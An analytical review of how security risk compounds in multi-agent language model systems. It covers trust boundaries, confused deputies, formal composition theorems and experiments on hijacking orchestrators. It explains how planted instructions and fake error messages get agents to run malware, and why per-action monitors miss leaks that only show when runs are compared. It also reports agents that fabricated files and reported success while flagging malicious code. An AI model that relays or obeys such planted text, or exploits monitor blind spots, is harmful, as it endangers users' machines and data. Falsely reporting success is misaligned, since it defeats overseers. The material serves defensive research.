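# How Risk Combines in Multi-Agent Language Model Systems: Trust Between Components and Interaction Effects

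## Components, trust between them, and what counts as an interaction effect

A multi-agent language model system is a group of two or more AI agents that pass messages, data or tasks to one another. Companies use such systems for jobs such as programming, IT support and repairing computer networks. Testing each agent separately, the natural way to judge whether a system is secure, can mislead. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Measuring how far the whole departs from its parts requires first stating what to expect from the parts, which is less obvious than it sounds.

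### The parts of a system

An *agent* is a language model that has instructions and tools and can take actions. It works in a loop in which the model writes out the next step, the software around it executes that step, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop of planning, acting and observing as the defining feature of an agent. *Tools* are the functions that this software can execute, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. *Shared memory* is any store that several agents read and write, such as a database or a folder. An *orchestrator* is the agent or program that assigns tasks to the other agents and collects their results. A *component* is any separately built part that can affect the others, including all of the above.

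Agents form a system when they influence each other, so *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, counts participants rather than models. Two agents that run on the same model form a multi-agent system if one's output can affect the other through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. An agent that samples a model five times and keeps the best answer doesn't qualify, because it is still one participant.

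One agent can also influence another through a shared file, without sending it a message. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model that o3 had asked to look up the list, created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days looking for the contents while people told them there were none. No attacker was involved in this case, which Reid and colleagues describe in their 2026 report, but an attacker who could write to the folder could have misled the agents in the same way.

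Deliberately connected agents were still uncommon outside programming in mid-2026, judging by the industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted. In programming, an orchestrator starts worker agents on sub-tasks in parallel. Elsewhere, agents serving different employees were more likely to interact incidentally, through shared documents, calendars and code.

### From a document to a command

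A company might have two agents. A *reader* opens outside material, such as emails and supplier invoices, and reports its contents, but cannot change anything. An *executor* can run commands on the company's machines. It takes requests from the reader and never opens outside material itself.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C passes on a rule for designers: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The reader and executor together break this rule, because a stranger's words can travel through the reader to the executor. Yet the reader on its own complies, since it has no more power than the stranger whose email it reads, and the executor appears to comply, since it receives messages only from inside the company.

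A *prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model and indirect if the attacker hides it in material the model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process marks the CV as data rather than instructions. SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, in which text typed into a web form can run as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that language models will never have an equally complete fix.

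An attacker who gets the reader to repeat an instruction still needs the executor to carry it out. The weakness that allows this is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user had no right to do, and the billing information was lost.

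A *confused deputy* is a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone else. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the system directory. The compiler "serves two masters", he wrote, and it had no way to indicate which of them it was opening a file for. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a token for the output file, and an ordinary user would have no token for the billing file.

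*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) restates the condition for language models: a user who lacks permission for a resource gives a command, and the agent uses its own permission to carry it out. For example, an employee with no access to the salary database asks an assistant with administrative rights for everyone's pay, and the assistant supplies it. The assistant can see the employee in this example, but in the reader-executor system the real requester is outside the company and the executor sees only the reader. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this as an unintended use of an authorized agent.

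The executor may comply because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends them a prompt, as Reid and colleagues point out in the 2026 report, and a request from another agent is just another prompt. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates such an attack with a search agent and a smart-lock agent. The search agent had no access to the tool that unlocks the front door, but its messages got the lock agent to use it. The attack worked both when the search agent was malicious from the start and when an honest search agent had picked up the instruction from retrieved content, as in the reader-executor system.

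The link between the reader and the executor is a *trust boundary*, a point where information or a request passes between components that should not automatically accept what they receive from each other. An attack is *trust exploitation* when it succeeds because a component accepts from another component what it would refuse from a stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping two maps of the system. A delegation map records who gave authority to whom, and a provenance map records where each piece of content came from. The attack looks routine on the delegation map, because the company gave the executor its powers and lets the reader send it requests. Only the provenance map shows that this request began in a stranger's email.

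### What the parts predict

Demonstrations establish that the route exists, but measuring how much the connection adds requires rates. As an invented example, suppose a security team tests the two agents separately. The reader, given a malicious document, passes the hidden instruction on in 30% of attempts. The executor, given the same instruction by an unknown sender, carries it out in 10% of attempts. Both figures are *attack success rates*, here the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. The term is also used for shares of runs or of models, so a rate means little without its unit.

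The *independence baseline* is the system risk that such stand-alone results predict if connecting the components changed nothing. "The sum of the parts" is a poor name for it, because the right calculation depends on what the attacker needs:

- If every step has to succeed, the risk is p1 × p2. For the malicious document that must get past both agents, this is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%.
- If one failure anywhere is enough, the risk is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2). The product is the chance that both components hold out, and what remains is the chance that at least one fails.

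Suppose both agents knew a password and the attacker could write to each of them. With the same two rates, the chance that at least one agent fails would be 1 − 0.70 × 0.90, or 37%. Adding the rates would give 40%, because that double-counts the 3% of cases in which both agents fail.

Reliability engineers make the same distinction. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes the series model, in which the system fails as soon as one component fails. In the parallel model, the system can survive a component's failure. The password case is a series system, while the two-step attack behaves like a parallel one because a single agent that resists is enough to stop it.

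The team then connects the agents and finds that the executor carries out the instruction in 80% of attempts when it comes from the reader.

| Quantity (all figures invented) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reader passes the instruction on | measured alone | 30% |
| Executor obeys an unknown sender | measured alone | 10% |
| Executor obeys the reader | measured in the system | 80% |
| Independence baseline | 0.30 × 0.10 | 3% |
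| Observed system risk | 0.30 × 0.80 | 24% |
| Interaction effect | 24% − 3% | 21 percentage points |
| Amplification ratio | 24% ÷ 3% | 8 |

The *interaction effect* is the difference between observed risk and the independence baseline. The *amplification ratio* is observed risk divided by a stated baseline. A team that used the wrong formula for the baseline would reach the opposite conclusion, because a system that fails 24% of the time looks safer than its parts when compared with a baseline of 37%.

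Unlike the interaction effect, the ratio does not depend on the reader's rate. The reader's 30% appears in both the baseline and the observed risk, so it cancels out, leaving 80 divided by 10. If a better filter cut the reader's rate to 3%, the ratio would still be 8, but the interaction effect would fall from 21 points to 2.1. That drop would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to deploy the system.

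Independence can also fail for reasons unrelated to trust. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents with similar models may likewise be vulnerable to the same text, which would make them fail together more than 3% of the time. But they cannot fail together more often than the more resistant one fails at all, so with stand-alone rates of 30% and 10%, shared weaknesses could raise the joint risk to 10% at most. At least 14 of the 24 points must therefore come from a change in how the executor responds once it is connected. That change need not be due to trust, since the reader may have rewritten the instruction in a more persuasive form. Sending the executor identical words under two different sender names would test whether trust plays a part.

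Calculating the risk of a larger system takes both formulas. Researchers who study computer networks draw attack graphs, which show every chain of steps that leads to a target. In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Singhal and Ou argue that counting vulnerabilities is not enough to determine how secure a network is, because attackers combine them. The simplest calculation multiplies the probabilities along each path, then applies the one-failure-is-enough formula across the paths. If a second, identical reader also sent requests to the executor, each path would have a baseline risk of 3%, and an attacker who tried both would have a 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, chance of success.

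That last step assumes that the paths are independent, but these two share an executor. If the executor responds to the attacker's text in the same way whichever reader delivers it, the correct figure is 0.10 × (1 − 0.70²), or 5.1%. The discrepancy is small here, but this kind of discrepancy is typical. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks* (Homer et al.) observes that attack paths in production systems are rarely independent and often share exploits.

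### Four roles for interaction

The interaction between agents may be the whole cause of a failure in a multi-agent system, or it may have nothing to do with it. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play, and each requires different evidence.

An *inherited* failure would happen even without the interaction. Suppose a malicious document gets the reader to write a false summary just as often after the team disconnects the executor. The failure is then the reader's own, and observing it in a multi-agent setting is no evidence about multi-agent systems. An *interaction-amplified* failure is possible without the interaction, but the interaction makes it more likely, more far-reaching or more lasting. The executor's jump from 10% to 80% is an example, identified by comparison with the same request from an unknown sender.

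*Composition-induced* failures appear only when agents or steps are combined. For example, one agent might tell anyone an employee's job grade, and another might tell anyone the pay for each grade. Neither gives out an employee's salary, but a person who asks both can work it out. To identify such a failure, an evaluator runs each agent alone and then both together, and checks that the harm occurs only in the joint run.

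An evaluator cannot test for a *structurally multi-agent* failure by removing agents, because the property under attack exists only between agents. Suppose three agents vote on whether to approve payments, and two of them secretly coordinate. Without the other agents there is no vote to corrupt, so the evaluator has nothing to compare. The evaluator has to keep all three agents and change how they interact, for instance by blocking the private channel between the two, and then check whether improper payments still go through.

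The same failure can get a different label depending on the comparison. If the team cuts the link between reader and executor, the attack on the company's machines never succeeds, so the failure counts as composition-induced. If it keeps the link but hides who sent the request, 3% of attempts still succeed, so the failure counts as amplified. The team could also merge the two into one agent that reads documents and runs commands. If that agent acted on a hidden instruction in 30% of attempts (also an invented figure), the two-agent system would be the safer design at 24%, with an amplification ratio of 0.8. Yang and colleagues note that one architecture may raise or lower risk under different models, roles or protected properties.

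All of these comparisons are legitimate. The team can cut the link to learn whether the attack needs the connection, conceal the sender to learn how much trust contributes, and merge the agents to learn whether dividing the work was a good idea. The same system can therefore have a ratio of 8 under one comparison and 0.8 under another, so a published figure is hard to use without its baseline. In practice, most of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited lack a comparison suited to the effect in question.

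## Formal results on why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

In the salary leak, one agent gives out job grades and another gives out the pay for each grade. A few lines of logic can describe this leak, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) builds a theory of agent safety on cases with the same structure. Its central theorem is correct and easy to check by hand, but the idea behind the theorem is older, and its consequences are narrower, than the paper suggests.

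### Two safe agents and a joint rule

Spera describes a system by its *capabilities* and the rules that connect them. A capability is anything the system can do or obtain, such as searching for flights or reading a user's profile. Each rule lists the capabilities it requires and those it yields. Once the system has all the required capabilities, the rule fires, and the system gains the yielded capabilities and keeps them. This structure is a *directed hypergraph*, in which each capability is a node and each rule is an arrow that can start from several nodes at once.

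The *closure* of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A. It is computed by applying every rule whose requirements are in the set, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera gives the example of a travel assistant that starts with two capabilities, parsing the user's request and retrieving the user's profile. The request unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The profile and the two searches together unlock price optimisation, which together with the visa check unlocks flight booking. After five rounds the assistant has all twelve capabilities in the example.

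The designer then picks a *forbidden set*, the capabilities that nobody should obtain. A starting set is *safe* if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The smallest example has three capabilities, a, b and f, of which only f is forbidden, and one rule, that a and b together yield f.

| Starting set | Does the rule fire? | Closure | Safe? |
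|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | No, b is missing | {a} | Yes |
| {b} | No, a is missing | {b} | Yes |
| {a, b} | Yes | {a, b, f} | No |

In the salary leak, a is the employee's job grade, b is the pay for each grade, and f is the employee's salary.

Two agents that cannot reach f separately cannot reach it together if every rule requires a single capability. Suppose two agents with starting sets A and B can together reach f. The rule that yielded f required one capability, the rule that yielded that one also required one, and so on back to a single starting capability. One of the two agents held it, and that agent could have reached f alone. So the closure of the union is the union of the closures, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and if neither closure contains f, the closure of the union doesn't either. Spera states this only for closures that do not overlap, but the argument works without that condition.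 A rule with two requirements breaks the argument because tracing back from f can then lead to two starting capabilities held by different agents.

The reader and the executor also fit the pattern. Here a is reading a stranger's text, b is running commands, and f is running a stranger's commands. However, Spera's model does not allow for the executor refusing. It pools everything the agents hold as soon as they work together, which amounts to assuming that they trust each other completely.

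Spera's definition of safety is also more demanding than a typical component test, because the closure covers every rule in the system, including rules that need another agent's capabilities. A security team testing one agent in isolation may not know those rules exist, so it could miss failures that the definition would catch.

To detect unsafe combinations, Spera proposes listing the *minimal unsafe sets*, which are unsafe but become safe if any one capability is removed. In the example, they are {a, b} and {f}. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets, so a new group can be checked against a complete list. Compiling the list is harder, because the number of minimal unsafe sets can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities.

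Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast algorithm. But checking a set of ten capabilities takes only eleven closure computations, one for the whole set and one with each capability left out, and Spera's own algorithm computes closures quickly. The claim could hold only if P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. Spera also claims that closures are *submodular*, meaning that each extra capability adds less as the set grows. The a-and-b example refutes this, because a and b each add one capability to an empty set on their own but add three together. Neither error affects the theorem about unions, but the second invalidates the paper's guarantees for choosing capabilities greedily, which rest on submodularity.

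Spera also concludes that systems whose components pass separate checks have no formal guarantee of safety, "regardless of how carefully those components are designed". This is too strong even within the model. If the designer bans *a* from every agent, the joint rule can never fire, whichever agents work together. More generally, banning at least one member of every minimal unsafe set makes every combination safe, and the designer can enforce the ban one agent at a time. The drawback is that no agent can then use *a* for harmless purposes. The theorem does show that a weaker check, that no agent can reach *f* by itself, is not enough to guarantee safety.

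### How common joint dependencies are

Spera looked for joint dependencies in 900 recorded sequences of tool use and found them in 383, or 42.6%. An automated rule counted a sequence if some step needed several capabilities jointly and no chain of single-requirement rules could have produced it. The rate was 47.4% in sequences from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that need several tools, and 36.5% in those from TaskBench, which breaks tasks down into graphs of tool calls. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the sequences by hand, and their agreement on the ToolBench sample was high, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance) of 0.81. Results from two more planned benchmarks were still pending.

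The 42.6% figure counts ordinary dependencies, such as a booking that needs both a price and a visa check, so it is not a rate of unsafe combinations. The capabilities need not belong to different agents. The paper acknowledges that the figure doesn't show that any safety incident occurred.

In 38.2% of joint dependencies, a simple workflow planner started a step before all its requirements were available. This is a scheduling mistake, but *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera's follow-up, treats each one as a case of two safe sets together reaching something forbidden. The follow-up also attributes the 900 sequences to a telecom deployment with twelve capabilities, while the original paper took them from public benchmarks. The counts are weak evidence until that conflict is resolved.

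Spera also has a commercial interest. The paper lists an affiliation with a company, Minerva CQ, and mentions a provisional patent on checking safety by closure. This matters little for the theorem, which anyone can verify from the table above, but it matters more for the counts and for the claim that companies need such checks.

The paper presents its theorem as, "to our knowledge", the first formal proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. In the review of related work, however, Spera grants that the failure of safe sets to combine safely is "not a new mathematical observation" and that security researchers have spent decades studying how privileges combine. The follow-up reproves the theorem in a few lines of Datalog, a database language built from if-then rules. The application to AI agents is still new. Computer security researchers had formally proved a similar failure in the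 1980s, for secrets rather than capabilities.

### Secrets that leak only through a connection

Military and government computers often serve both high-level users, who handle secrets, and low-level users, who must not learn them. *Noninterference* is the requirement that nothing low-level users see depends on what high-level users do. For systems with unpredictable behaviour, Daryl McCullough used a generalised form, which requires that low-level users can never rule out any high-level activity from what they see. He showed that two systems can each satisfy this generalised requirement but violate it when connected. His papers on connecting secure systems include *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

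*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) works through McCullough's example. System 1 accepts secret jobs from high-level users and returns each job when it is finished. A low-level user can send the command *cancel*, which System 1 eventually acknowledges. If no secret job is in progress at that moment, it may or may not add the message *nothing to cancel*. System 2 is similar but sends no acknowledgement.

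Neither system leaks information by itself. The message *nothing to cancel* means that no job is in progress now, but the system may already have finished many. The absence of the message is equally uninformative, because sending it is optional.

McCullough then joined the systems in a loop. System 1 sends its finished jobs to system 2, which processes them and sends them back. System 1 also passes on its acknowledgement of the cancel command, so both systems check for unfinished jobs at the same moment. A secret job that enters the loop never leaves it, and if transfers are instantaneous, one of the systems is always working on it. The systems therefore can't both report *nothing to cancel* while a secret job exists. A low-level user who sees this message from both systems knows that no high-level user has submitted anything.

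McLean put numbers on the leak. Suppose that a system with no job in progress sends the optional message half the time. Suppose also that each system works too fast for anyone to catch it busy when it runs alone, so that on its own it leaks nothing at all. Once they are connected, the low-level user sees the following:

| Messages seen | No secret job | Secret job in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
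| Only system 1's | 25% | 25% |
| Only system 2's | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

A malicious program with access to the secrets can use this difference to send signals by either submitting a job or not submitting one. McLean puts the channel's capacity at about 0.17 bits per signal (the probabilities in the table give 0.16). The independence baseline is zero, so the interaction effect is the full 0.16 bits and the amplification ratio is undefined.

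McLean found that feedback causes the failure. If system 1 passed its output to system 2 and got nothing back, the pair would still satisfy generalised noninterference. The property requires that, for any secret activity and any low-level view, some possible history of the system contains both. In a one-way chain, system 2 only has to accept what system 1 sends, but in a loop system 1 must also accept what comes back, so fewer histories are possible. The low-level user can then learn more from what they see. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a method of composition that preserves it with feedback.

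Some stricter properties also hold when systems are connected in loops. McCullough proposed one called restrictiveness, and *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes how systems that satisfy it form a larger system that also satisfies it. McLean proposed separability, which requires every possible high-level (secret) history to be compatible with every possible low-level history. Separability is simpler than restrictiveness but suits only systems in which low-level events never affect high-level ones.

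Orchestrators depend on feedback because they use the result of one task to decide on the next. So even if each agent keeps its secrets when tested alone, the connected system may leak them. A search for dangerous joint rules might also miss the leak, because the connection in McCullough's example removes possible behaviours, whereas the combination in Spera's adds an ability that neither agent had.

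### Checking one action at a time

Many safeguards for agents inspect each action separately and allow or block it. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that even a single agent can get around such checks using only actions that look acceptable. In their example, an assistant arranging a meeting may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the assistant offers the other party slot 10 if a certain busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if that busy slot holds a confidential interview. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both cases, so each offer is acceptable, but the choice between them depends on why the user is busy.

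The rule is that two runs with the same authorised information must lead to the same disclosure. A single run can't break a rule about pairs, so every run is compliant when viewed alone. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never flags a compliant run will therefore miss every violation, however intelligent it is, because it can never flag anything.

Pandey and colleagues gave the calendar case to nine language models, each acting as a monitor in 30 trials. When the models judged the actions one by one, eight approved everything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also blocked one in a trial with no leak. All nine blocked an openly improper email in every trial, so leniency alone doesn't explain the approvals. When the researchers showed the models both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. Judging by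 their designs, none of the six published safeguards the researchers reviewed compares runs.

A designer can accept false alarms, audit the agent afterwards with paired cases, or run a monitor that compares runs. The designer can also prevent the problem by having the assistant compose its offer from a calendar that shows only free and busy times, since the offer then cannot depend on the reasons for the busy times.

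### A definition that survives composition

Cryptographers ran into the same problem and responded by changing their definition of security. *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, a tutorial by Canetti, gives an example in which two parties run a protocol to agree on a secret key. The protocol includes an odd instruction to answer yes if anyone sends a message equal to the key and no otherwise. This is harmless when the protocol runs alone, because an outsider has practically no chance of guessing the key.

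The parties then encrypt an order, either "buy" or "sell", by combining it with the key using exclusive or, which cancels out when repeated. An eavesdropper combines the encrypted order with the word "buy" and submits the result as a guess at the key. A yes means the order was "buy", and a no means it was "sell". Either way, the eavesdropper can now work out the key. Yet the encryption and the key exchange are each secure when used alone, and the encryption is unbreakable.

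*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) defines security in a way that excludes such protocols. The definition starts with an *ideal functionality*, an imaginary trusted party that does the protocol's job perfectly. For key exchange, the trusted party would give both participants the same random key and tell nobody else. The definition then represents everything outside the real protocol, including other protocols, their users and their attackers, as one program called the *environment*. The environment chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout the run. The real protocol is secure if no environment can distinguish it from the ideal functionality.

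An attacker on the real protocol sees messages that do not exist in the ideal version, so the definition allows a *simulator* to make up equivalent ones using only what the ideal functionality would reveal. For every attacker, there must be a simulator such that no efficient environment can tell the real protocol from the ideal one, except with negligible probability.

The key exchange with the odd instruction fails this test. The environment receives the key as an output because other protocols will use it, so it can tell the attacker to submit either the key or a random string. The real participants always answer correctly, but the simulator doesn't know the key and can only guess. Older definitions let the environment talk to the attacker only before and after the run, so it couldn't give this instruction in time.

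By Canetti's composition theorem, a protocol that meets this definition can replace the ideal functionality inside any larger protocol with essentially the same effect. This holds even when many copies run at once, alongside protocols the designers have never seen. The theorem works because the rest of the larger system is itself an environment. If it behaved noticeably differently after the replacement, it could distinguish the real protocol from the ideal one, which the definition rules out.

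A strict check on a single component can therefore be enough, but some tasks can't pass it without a trusted set-up. Canetti and Fischlin report in *Universally Composable Commitments* that no two-party protocol for *commitment*, the digital counterpart of a sealed bid, can pass in the plain model, which has no such set-up. With a set-up such as a trusted registry of public keys, protocols exist for practically any task.

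### What agents would have to satisfy

Applying this standard to the reader first requires specifying an ideal reader. This is feasible for invoices, where the ideal reader returns only the supplier, the amount and the due date. For a job such as "summarise this email helpfully", nobody can write down the one correct output, or even the exact range of acceptable ones.

The reader would then have to be indistinguishable from the ideal against every efficient environment, including one that adapts its text to the reader's replies. The hypothetical reader, which passes on hidden instructions in 30% of attempts, fails this standard, and one that did so in 0.1% of attempts would fail too. Testing can't guarantee that a reader meets the standard, because it covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Cryptographers instead derive such guarantees from the assumption that certain mathematical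 problems are hard. If David C is right that language models may never have a complete fix for prompt injection, a reader that writes free text may never meet the standard.

Shared state is another obstacle because the basic composition theorem does not cover separate protocol runs that use a common subroutine or store. Cryptographers need additional theorems for those cases. The basic theorem would not apply to the AI Village agents that misled one another through a shared folder.

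Some researchers have applied parts of this approach to agents. *MAGIQ* (2026) uses universal composability to analyse a governance system for multiple agents, with an ideal functionality for each building block. Such a proof can show that the protocols agents use are secure, but not whether a model will follow instructions in a malicious invoice. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) deals more directly with the models. It defines a security game for agents' access control, in which an attacker tries to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also splits the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness into modules and proves that the split is sound.

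Noninterference has turned out to be easier to achieve. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents and proves, in the proof checker Lean, that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference, even when agents write and run their own code. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes. It comes from *information-flow control*, in which the system labels data and restricts where labelled data may go, so designers don't have to predict what a model will write.

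However, labels spread. An agent that reads one confidential file may have to treat everything it writes afterwards as confidential, and the system may then block harmless actions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines how this loss depends on the number of agents, their arrangement and their tools. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents can reduce the loss, but even the best arrangement in the study could not reliably prevent it. The paper therefore calls for ways to remove labels when it is safe.

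### Possibility and frequency

None of these proofs yields a failure rate for a real system. In Spera's model, a rule either fires or doesn't, and the paper leaves probabilistic rules to future research. McLean's figure of about 0.17 bits follows from the assumption that an idle system sends its message half the time.

Pandey and colleagues tested working agents on one calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible but several together exceeded what the user had agreed to. With no safeguard, an agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A safeguard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose reduced this only to 20 of 60, while one that tracked the total disclosed reduced it to zero.

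An agent running on another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit in 60 runs, even without a safeguard. Checking actions one at a time had the same weakness for both agents, so no one could have predicted from a proof of that weakness that one agent would fail in 37% of runs and the other in none.

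## Experiments that change who makes the request

To measure how often agents obey each other when they shouldn't, several teams have given models harmful instructions by different routes, such as from a user, in a document or from another agent, and compared how often the models complied. Compliance depends on the route, but it is harder to tell whether it depends on trust, because the experiments usually changed more than the sender.

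### How an instruction loses its origin

Suppose an attacker writes an instruction into an invoice that the reader agent will open. The reader agent concludes that the invoice needs a certain program and asks the executor agent to run it. This request is short and ordinary, and it comes from another agent in the system. It doesn't mention the invoice or the attacker, and it no longer contains any odd wording that might have given the attacker away. The executor agent has the authority that the attacker lacked, so it runs the program.

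*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this "laundering the adversary's requests" and identifies it as a case of Hardy's confused deputy. The paper's attacks exploit the status reports and error messages that an orchestrator uses to decide which agent acts next. In the simplest attack, the user asks to see a file that contains a fake error message saying the file must be run before it will open. The file-reading agent passes this message to the orchestrator, which treats it as a real error. Orchestrators are supposed to find another way when a step fails, so this one tells the code-running agent to run the file.

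Warnings, like origins, can get lost between agents. In several runs, a coding agent recognised a program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the program. One agent's refusal stops an attack only if the other agents learn of it and act on it. In another run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it.

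### Hijacking the orchestrator

Triedman and colleagues call their attack *control-flow hijacking* because it changes which agents act and what they do next. They tested it on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They tried three of AutoGen's ways to organise agents. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a written task list, Selector has an orchestrator but no such list, and Round-Robin has the agents act in a fixed order.

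In the main experiment, a malicious web page led the system to download a program that would have given the attacker remote control of the user's computer. The researchers altered the code-running agent so that it recorded the attempt instead of running the program. They tried three false error messages and two phrasings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. Its last column gives the rate when the user openly asked the system to do the same harmful thing.

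| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 0% (GPT-4o only) |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 50% |

Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five systems. Those averages don't match the means for individual models, which run from 48.5% to 76.5%. Success also depended heavily on the form of the attack. A malicious file already on the computer succeeded in 67% to 77% of runs on AutoGen but only 3% on MetaGPT. A web page that contained both the false error message and the program succeeded in 19% to 22% of runs on AutoGen.

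The results of open requests and hijacking differ most for GPT-4o. It refused 72% of open requests and carried out none, yet systems built on it ran the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of hijacking runs. The Gemini models never refused an open request and accounted for 61 of the 67 that succeeded. On MetaGPT, open requests succeeded 50% of the time, slightly above the 45% average that the researchers give for the hijacking attack.

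The open request named the harmful action, while the attack presented it as a routine step in opening a file. GPT-4o may therefore have failed to recognise what it was doing, so its jump doesn't measure trust. The open requests also went to whole systems rather than to individual agents, so the results don't provide an independence baseline. The attack worked in 60% to 100% of runs on Round-Robin, even though that system has no orchestrator to pick the next agent. Its agents could see part of each other's history, which was apparently enough to carry the instruction to the agent that runs code.

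Triedman and colleagues also tried three older templates for indirect prompt injection, which succeeded in at most 1% of runs, far less often than a text written for multi-agent systems. The researchers conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different kind of attack, but it is a form of indirect prompt injection because text hidden in a web page makes agents follow an attacker's instructions.

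These rates come from four models that are now old. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for a related weakness but did not use the same attack. An orchestrator worked with four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of orchestrator model and agent software. With the OpenCode software, the figure was 48.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 100% for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6. Newer orchestrators can evidently still give too much weight to a bad report, but these figures don't measure how often the 2025 attack would succeed against them.

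### One command by three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, set out to compare routes directly. They gave 18 models the job of running an agent with access to a computer's command line, and tried to get each agent to install malware. The instruction arrived in one of three ways:

- In direct injection, the user typed it.
- In the document attack, a user asked a harmless question, and the agent looked up the answer in a document that contained the instruction as hidden text.
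- In the peer attack, the agent that read the document had no access to the command line. It passed the command to a second agent that did.

The researchers wrote six prompts by combining three versions of the command with two manipulative messages. They ran each prompt up to three times on each route and counted a model as vulnerable if it installed the malware in any run. By that measure, 17 of the 18 models were vulnerable to direct injection, 15 to the document attack and all 18 to the peer attack. In the document and peer attacks, the user usually still received a correct answer and so had no reason to suspect anything.

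Fifteen models were vulnerable on every route. Only three changed:

| Model | From the user | From a document | From a peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Vulnerable | Resisted | Vulnerable |
| llama3.3:70b | Vulnerable | Resisted | Vulnerable |
| llama4:16x17b | Resisted | Resisted | Vulnerable |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and that models will carry out a peer's command after refusing the same command from a user. By their own measure, only one model obeyed peers but refused users. The other two obeyed both and refused only commands from documents. The model llama3.3:70b installed the malware for the user with all six prompts and for the peer with five, which does not suggest that it trusted the peer more.

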